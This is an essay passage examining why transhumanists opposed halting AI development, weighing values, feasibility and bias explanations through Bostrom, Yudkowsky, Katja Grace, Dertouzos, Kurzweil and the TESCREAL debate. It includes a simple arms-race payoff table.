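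Häggström's strongest objection was that Bostrom did not mention consent. He wanted at least a solid majority of the world's population to approve before anyone built superintelligence, but he did not demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. The surgery comparison makes the omission more striking, since a surgeon has to ask the patient. Bostrom told a commenter who raised a similar point that the patient does make the final decision, and that an analysis of the odds can help whoever has to choose. He expected the real decision to come from processes that were neither ideal nor fully legitimate. But his own results give a reason to ask people, since an average cannot settle whose preference should win if an 80-year-old and a 40-year-old should want launches at very different levels of risk.

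Bostrom told his critics that he would not argue for the person-affecting view as his considered position. He said it might be one voice among several in a "moral parliament", in which a person gives moral theories seats according to how plausible they seem. He wrote in the paper that the analysis does not "on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

Several readers thought these qualifications were too easy to miss. The paper's abstract opens by stating, without any condition, that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery. When one reader said that a paper should put its main assumptions up front, Bostrom asked, "More up front than in the title?", referring to the subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. The reader answered that existing people care about the future, so the subtitle does not tell readers that the paper leaves this concern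 out.

Bostrom admitted that people would probably quote the paper loosely, and this soon happened. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized it in issue 445 of his newsletter *Import AI* under a heading that said superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it".

In a note at the top of the online version, Bostrom wrote that he had originally planned to analyse the best timing from the impersonal view as well, but had left this for future work, which he said "might never get done". That analysis could easily reverse the paper's advice. *Astronomical Waste* implies that waiting thousands of years would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by even a thousandth of a percentage point.

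## Values or feasibility as the cause of the stance

Bostrom's 2026 paper gives people who want very long lives a reason to refuse a long halt. It doesn't explain why transhumanists refused one in 2000, since they may have acted for a different reason. Finding the cause requires asking what would have changed their minds.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Three explanations fit the basic facts:

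1. *Values.* Transhumanists rejected a halt because they wanted what AI would bring, and they would have rejected even a halt that worked.
2. *Feasibility.* They rejected a halt because they thought it could not work, and they would have accepted one that did.
3. *Bias.* They sincerely thought that a halt could not work, but they thought so partly because they did not want one.

The explanations lead to different expectations about what the record should contain:

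| Evidence | Values | Feasibility | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| What insiders later said about themselves | They wanted the benefits too much to wait | They would have waited if they had seen a way | They kept finding new reasons for an old plan |
| How closely they studied a halt | They hardly cared whether it could work | As closely as any other difficult plan | They gave up on it sooner than on other difficult plans |
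| People with other hopes | Those without the hopes accept a halt | Those who agree about enforcement agree about the halt | Those without the hopes think a halt easier |
| When people changed their minds | When their hopes faded | When they learned something new about enforcement | When a halt began to serve their hopes |

The bias explanation is the hardest to test, since a critic can apply it to any argument about enforcement, good or bad. Even if bias explains why someone accepts an argument, the argument may still be right, just as an airline may be unsafe even if a man is too quick to believe so because he is afraid of flying.

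### Yudkowsky on his younger self

The most detailed testimony is a series of blog posts in which Yudkowsky examined his own mistakes. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with a book he read at nine, *A Step Farther Out* by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, which argued against predictions that the Earth would soon run out of resources. He grew up dividing the world into the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination and steam engines. When someone said that technology has risks as well as benefits, he assumed they wanted either to win easy applause or to regulate the technology out of existence.

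In 2008 he still thought there was some basis for this. He cited an estimate that slow approval of new drugs in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by catching harmful drugs, and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. On those figures, the delay does between 4 and 24 times as much harm as good. He had therefore learned to weigh the harm of delay, in the case of a real regulator, before he had any opinion about halting AI. But this reasoning does not carry over to a technology that might kill everyone, which a bad drug cannot do.

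In 1997 or 1998, he argued about nanotechnology with other enthusiasts, who claimed that defence would be easy. Some talked of unbreakable walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and during the argument he first realised that some technologies might put all of humanity at risk. He asked himself how he could have missed this and concluded that he must have been "too emotionally attached to the benefits" he expected.

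Yudkowsky then decided that people had to develop AI at full speed so that it would exist before nanotechnology did. He admitted in *Raised in Technophilia* that this had been his plan all along and that only his reason for it was new.

This is the best evidence for the bias explanation, because the plan was older than the argument for it. Its strength depends on how often an unbiased person would have done the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after such a discovery someone with no attachment to AI would have kept the old plan one time in four, and someone attached to AI three times in four. The episode would then triple the odds that attachment was at work, raising an even chance to 75 percent. But an unbiased person might well have kept the plan, since AI could really have been the best defence against nanotechnology.

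The new reason was that AI had to win a race against nanotechnology, which assumes that nobody could stop nanotechnology. This is also not quite the claim that nobody could stop AI. If people could have halted both, there would have been no race. Yudkowsky's hopes may therefore have distorted a judgement that was partly about nanotechnology.

In a later post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he described how he finally stopped. Late in 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw that, as far as they made sense at all, they would have led to disaster. He dropped his plan to start programming and admitted that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI. He then asked why he had not done this in 2001, when he already knew that an AI would not be friendly by default. He gave three reasons and ranked them:

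- He "might also have flinched away" from slowing his progress towards the singularity, which had seemed so right and necessary.
- Mostly, he did not want to say that he was not ready to write code. People in his field respected those who had a program, or at least a company that would write one once it had money.
- Above all, he did not feel that failure was possible. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that cars crash but does not wear a seat belt.

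He put the wish for the singularity lowest in this list and qualified it with "might", but it also lies behind the reason he put highest. He wrote that he had thought of the future as indestructible because he had grown up treasuring it above his own life. He expected that if humanity survived long enough, the singularity would happen and would be too intelligent to go wrong.

This bias differs from the one in the third explanation because it affected his estimate of the danger, and only indirectly his opinion of a halt. Someone who feels that an AI disaster cannot really happen will see little point in a delay, even one that is easy to enforce. He may then think the question of whether a halt is possible is not important enough to check, and so accept a weak argument that it is impossible.

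Yudkowsky also admitted that he used to make a feasibility argument he no longer trusted. When AI researchers are told to take time over safety, they often reply that less careful projects will beat them. He suspected that researchers could vividly imagine a rival's headline, but that the deaths of six billion people through their own mistake did not feel as real to them.

The argument reappeared immediately in the comments. One reader, whom another addressed as Shane Legg, was presumably the Shane Legg who co-founded DeepMind two years later. He wrote that making an AI friendly would probably take longer than building a powerful one, so anyone who insisted on making it friendly first would probably lose the race. The other reader answered that there is no point in getting there sooner unless you know the result will be good.

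These posts may be unreliable in the way memoirs often are. Yudkowsky was describing his thoughts from six to ten years earlier, and a story about hope leading a clever young man astray suited his aim of teaching readers to reason better. But he gained little by admitting that he had planned something lethal, since he was still asking people to trust his institute with the same problem. His documents from the time also match the order of events he remembered. He wrote the first version of *Staring into the Singularity* at 17, before the argument about diamond walls, and by 1999 he was giving the race against nanotechnology as a reason for haste.

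### Ambitious plans and hopeless ones

Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she said the project was based at MIRI but fairly separate from it. She therefore knew the community well when she criticised it in December 2022, three months before Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt.

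*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) opens with an imagined conversation between two groups. The first fears that AI will kill everyone, so it proposes to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness. When the second group calls this ambitious, the first answers that the project is important and that its members are very smart. They work on it for fifteen years and give up. The second group then asks whether it might be worth trying to stop anyone from building the dangerous machine. The first replies that this would mean coordinating a great many people, and that they may be arrogant but "we aren't delusional".

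She thought the mistake was to hold the two plans to different standards. If people had been as quick to give up on technical safety as they were on the other plan, she wrote, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up. The same double standard appears in the institute's own papers. In a 2001 paper, Yudkowsky planned for a machine that would police the whole Solar System, yet declared that no human institution could achieve relinquishment.

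Hope for the singularity is one explanation for transhumanists' opposition to halting AI. People who want a godlike machine will put up with the difficulties of building it, while a halt offers them nothing they want except survival. But there are other explanations. A few programmers can start designing an AI without anyone's permission, whereas a halt needs the agreement of governments they have never dealt with. Transhumanists also believed that a failed ban would make things worse, while a failed research project would only waste some money. And people tend to prefer plans that use the skills they have.

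A reader named Pat Gratton noticed something similar in 2000 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology. The institute's news site published his comments on the same page as *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. Gratton had been reading Jane Jacobs, who contrasted the morals of people who trade with those of "guardians", such as soldiers and officials. He found virtually no guardians among the members, and he expected them to overlook concerns that any guardian would have raised. Regardless of its hopes, a group whose members have never enforced a rule may well conclude that rules cannot be enforced.

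Grace listed eight motives and habits that she called "less endorsable", less altruistic or sillier than the official arguments. The first was the wish to live to see utopia. She wrote that a small delay makes little difference to posterity but could mean that people alive now die just before everyone else stops dying, so it is tempting to aim for a safe AI in time to save this generation. The other seven included discomfort at seeming to side with Luddites, fascination with working out how minds work, a dislike of obstructing other people's projects, and a tendency to associate "slow down AI" with terrorism. She said only that such things had come up at least once in conversation or seemed to be going on, so her list is evidence that the motive existed but little evidence of how common it was.

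One habit on her list bears on feasibility. She suspected that people treated every limited force as either unlimited or worthless, and so counted a temporary halt as no halt. Yudkowsky's 2001 argument about computing power follows this pattern, since it gave little weight to the years in which a weakening ban would still have held.

She also offered a way to recognise reluctance. If you suggest going to the beach, a friend who wants to go will find a car and some towels. Another friend says that a parcel is coming, and when you solve that problem, that it might be windy, and then that it will soon be dinner time. You can conclude that he doesn't want to go. Similarly, people who oppose a halt because of some obstacle should become less opposed when the obstacle shrinks. Max More set the obstacles aside in his reply to Joy and still objected. Yudkowsky became less opposed, and asked for a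 halt in 2023 when he saw signs that the public might support one.

To show that the obstacles were smaller than people thought, Grace collected technologies that people had held back for reasons of safety or ethics, including human cloning, nuclear power and the genetic modification of babies, for which a scientist in China went to prison. By her account, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year. The ban is a good example of how long people can hold back a technology, and of the harm this can do. If it lasted 30 years and delayed a vaccine that would have prevented even a tenth of the deaths, 1.5 million people died because of it. The examples also differ from AI, because a country that halts AI might give up far more power than one that refuses to clone people.

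### Comparing people with and without the hopes

If transhumanist hopes caused people to reject Joy's proposal, people without those hopes should have found it more attractive, but Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, did not. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, September 2000), he called it arrogant to suppose that people can foresee what a technology will do. Engineers had built the Arpanet so that researchers could share expensive machines, and nobody expected the Internet that grew from it to be used mainly for the Web. Even with hindsight, he wrote, people cannot agree whether cars have been good for society.

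His second argument was that the danger Joy described was imaginary. Computers were getting faster, but he argued that "if you move your arms faster you won't get brighter." He saw no research that would lead to intelligent machines, and he wanted to wait for better evidence than imagination. He did not promise anyone a longer life. He concluded that people should stay ready to stop when danger is imminent, and use their feelings and faith as well as reason to decide when it is.

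Ray Kurzweil wrote to the magazine that he agreed with the conclusion but had reached it by "a very different route". *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* then set out the difference. Kurzweil thought that machines were already becoming more intelligent, and he had recently talked with a German speaker through a computer that translated both sides of the conversation. He also pointed out that computer viruses copy themselves without being clever. He shared Joy's fear of such technologies, but he thought that a country that gave them up would commit economic suicide. He repeated that a broad ban would deprive people of the benefits and drive the work underground.

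Dertouzos replied that human needs stay the same even as transistors multiply, and that nobody knew whether machine intelligence would ever come. Yet he agreed with all four precautions Kurzweil proposed (professional guidelines, regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance), though he thought them incomplete. Kurzweil, whose hopes were among the largest in the field, was thus at least as willing to accept limits as Dertouzos, who did not share them.

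Brown and Duguid (2001) criticised Joy on different grounds in *Don't Count Society Out*. They accepted that self-copying technologies pose a profound challenge, but thought that most technological prophecy has "tunnel vision" and leaves out how society constantly slows and redirects inventions. They wrote that this can make the road ahead seem unavoidable. The same objection counts against the transhumanists who told Joy that nobody could stop AI.

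The people in this debate fill every combination of hope and stance:

| | Wanted to stop or slow the work | Opposed giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Hoped for the singularity | den Otter, Wood, Yudkowsky since 2023 | More, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky in 2001 |
| Did not | Joy, Torres | Dertouzos |

So some people rejected a halt without holding these hopes, and others held them but did not reject a halt. The hopes may still have made rejection more likely, just as smoking makes lung cancer more likely even though some smokers never get it and some non-smokers do.

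Dertouzos is also a poor comparison because he shared neither the transhumanists' hopes nor their fears, and a person who expects no intelligent machines has no reason to halt them. A more useful comparison is with people who expected dangerous superhuman machines and did not long for them. The clearest example is Joy, who accepted the forecast of Kurzweil and Moravec and concluded that people should stop developing such machines. Torres, who gave up the hopes and still regards the race to build AI as dangerous, wants a permanent ban. If the table included only people who took the danger seriously, the bottom right-hand cell would be empty.

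That is the best support for the values explanation from comparing people, but it rests on two people, both of whom became known because they called for a stop. Someone with Joy's fears and none of the transhumanist hopes who thought a ban impossible would have had little reason to publish an essay saying so. Bill Hibbard may have been close to this position in 2003, when he called a ban technically impossible on the SL4 list and asked for regulation. But he is hard to place because he also expected AI to create wealth and free people from work.

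### Changing sides without changing hopes

MIRI changed its stance in 2023 but still thought it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Its call for a halt therefore cannot have come from losing interest in the singularity, which counts against the simplest values explanation.

The bias explanation does better, because a halt served transhumanist hopes once the institute's staff expected AI to kill everyone. A biased member who wanted to live for centuries would then have begun to find a halt easier to imagine.

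The dates don't quite fit this. MIRI's main research programme had largely failed by the end of 2020, but as late as June 2022 Yudkowsky insisted that a halt would only postpone the end. If wishful thinking had shaped his view of what was possible, he should have started to believe in a halt as soon as nothing else could save the future he wanted. He changed his mind in March 2023, after friends told him how outsiders reacted to the danger, which is when the feasibility explanation predicts a change.

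An older message points the same way. A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted Yudkowsky as writing, on 9 December 2002, that he would like research organisations to work on making humans more intelligent. He would gladly give them his ideas if somebody spent at least a hundred million dollars a year on it and solved the legal problems with the drug regulator. But humanity was not paying enough attention, he wrote, and "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computers kept improving. He and Soares now support much the same plan, which he rejected then for lack of money and time.

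These 20 years are hard to explain by his hopes alone. He dated the collapse of his "childhood technophilia" to late 2002. If that attitude had been the main thing that kept him from taking a halt seriously, he should have reconsidered the idea soon afterwards, but he didn't do so publicly until 2023. His remark in 2026 that angry libertarian literature had given him too low an opinion of politicians suggests a second influence, which outlasted the first. Distrust of governments is also a value, but people with no interest in living for ever can hold it.

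Neglect may be enough to explain much of the delay, since Yudkowsky had assumed that a halt had no popular support. Grace thought the topic had been almost taboo, and that people in her circle talked too much to one another and to sceptical academics. She had raised the danger with a shop assistant selling make-up and a taxi driver in Santiago, and both were already worried. These are anecdotes, and it is easy to agree with a customer, but anyone in the community could have made the same informal test years earlier. People often leave an assumption unchecked because everyone they know shares it, even when they have no strong wish for it to be true.

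### Arms races, friends and other dangers

Some of the reasons that circulated just before 2023 had little to do with utopia. In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, to imagine a world in which oil companies and environmentalists thought of themselves as one community, went to the same parties and changed jobs freely between Exxon and Greenpeace. He thought AI worked like this, with two of the biggest safety teams employed by DeepMind and OpenAI. Grace summarised his reasons against trying to slow AI as follows:

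1. A slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, so others would win the race.
2. Getting the whole world to cooperate would be extremely hard.
3. Campaigning against AI companies would betray friends whose goodwill makes the companies safer.

The friendship reason applies only to a group that had become close to the AI companies, and it could not have influenced anyone in 2000, before those companies existed. Grace answered that AI researchers have no right to endanger the world, so asking them to be careful breaks no agreement. She added that most people have no friends at AI companies and could campaign without betraying anyone.

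She tested the reason about races with a simple game. Two countries have ten units of wealth each, and building a weapon costs one unit. If only one country builds, it takes the other's ten. Building is then always better, whatever the other country does. She next supposed that if anyone builds, there is an even chance that both countries lose everything. The same calculation works for any chance p of disaster:

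| | The other country holds back | The other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| You build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |

If the other country holds back, a country should build only when p is below 45 percent; if the other builds, the threshold rises to 90 percent. Between those figures, each country should do whatever the other does, so they could agree to stop and neither would gain by cheating. Above 90 percent, neither should build. Grace stressed that the numbers are made up and that losing everyone would be far worse than ten times the cost of a weapon.

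The result of an argument about races depends on how likely a disaster seems, so hope can still influence it. The younger Yudkowsky did not feel that failure was possible. Anyone who feels that way will see an ordinary arms race in which holding back is foolish, while a more frightened person in the same situation would see a reason to negotiate.

Other people's hopes can also make a halt harder. Grace quoted Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. His argument is about feasibility and would hold even if he did not care about such cures himself.

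An older reason not to halt AI was that advanced AI would protect humanity from other dangers. In 2015 Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had studied the value of the far future, used survey estimates of various risks to argue that speeding up AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the worst catastrophes. Bostrom had made a similar case in 2002. People who cared most about survival sincerely held this view, and its strength depended on AI being less dangerous than the risks it would protect against. Grace wrote in 2022 that she had not heard the argument recently. Since then AI has come to look like the larger danger to most people in this circle, so it makes sense that they stopped using the argument.

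Grace had also heard people ask whether humanity was supposed to never build powerful AI and die when the Sun swallows the Earth. She found it hard to understand why anyone would expect a halt to last that long. The question resembles Bostrom's worry about permanent stagnation. Someone who asks it assumes a permanent ban, and may be rejecting a pause because of a fear that applies only to a permanent ban.

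### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru have made the broadest claim about the influence of transhumanist values. Their 2024 paper traces the goal of building artificial general intelligence to a group of ideas they call TESCREAL, and traces those ideas to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. The word comes from the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to extropianism, rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings, and longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, introduces the paper.

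In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres granted that Microsoft and Google want profit, but called the TESCREAL ideas the other, "no less integral" part of the explanation, and transhumanism their backbone. In the interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius quotes Torres's account of how these ideas connect to AI, in which superintelligence is the most straightforward way to reach a utopia of abundance, immortality and trillions of people in space.

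The critic Dale Carrico had said some of this earlier on his blog, Amor Mundi. In the comments under *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a reader summarized one of his charges as the claim that singularitarians are religious cultists who await superhuman beings and hope to shed their flesh. The reader replied that environmentalism and socialism show similar parallels, and that ultimately one has to examine whether the predictions are plausible.

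In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres and Gebru in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan accepted that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that intelligence descended from humanity can and should spread to the stars. But Yudkowsky wants to stop AI indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that delay kills people. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

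This is a serious problem for using the thesis to explain opposition to a halt, because something two people share cannot explain why they disagree. It might still explain why both care so much about AI and why neither wants a permanent ban.

Brennan also objected that Torres writes as if everyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. The thesis can survive this objection if it is about the origins of the AI race and not about each person in it. The organisation Globaia notes in its summary of the paper that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideas. Someone can work on AI for the wages even though transhumanist beliefs may be the reason the race exists.

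It is harder to know whether the companies would have raced to build AI anyway. Shane Legg appears to have been reading Yudkowsky in 2008, which supports the claim that the community influenced the founders of an important company, but it isn't evidence of what Google would have done without DeepMind. A firm that saw a way to automate office work with AI would have wanted to do so whether or not its founders hoped to live forever.

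Brennan thought the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists was about facts, since anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI whatever their philosophy. This seems right about what people prioritize but wrong about whether they would support a permanent ban on superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Torres both fear what the AI companies are doing and want them to stop. They differ over whether humanity should ever build a superintelligence, partly because they disagree about whether anyone could control it and partly because only Yudkowsky wants the world that might follow. Later in the essay, Brennan conceded this and described the disagreement as entirely about what utopia should look like.

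Torres also faces the feasibility problem that the transhumanists raised against Joy. Brennan pointed out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, while condemning Yudkowsky for accepting military strikes to enforce one. Torres has not explained what else would stop a country that refused to comply.

### Hopes and fears in surveys

A survey could test the link between hopes and stance more directly by asking the same people how much they want AI to end ageing and whether they would support a halt. If the hopes matter, those who most want an end to ageing should be the least willing to stop. The survey would need to compare people who give the same estimates of the danger and of the chance that a halt would hold, because enthusiasts also tend to think AI is safer.

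Published surveys seem to have covered either hopes for longer life or views on a pause, but not both. Grace cites a nationally representative British survey that presented people with eight stories about what AI might do. Only two, about AI making life easier and AI extending life, made them more excited than worried. The survey had no question about a pause. The published account of the 2025 American poll, in which 64 percent wanted superintelligence to wait, includes no answers about longer life.

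The surveys suggest that many ordinary people find longer life an attractive use of AI and that many would also put off superintelligence. It is unknown whether the same people hold both views, because the surveys asked different questions in different countries, years apart. If some do, they may think that ordinary medical AI can lengthen their lives, or they may want a longer life less than Max More does.
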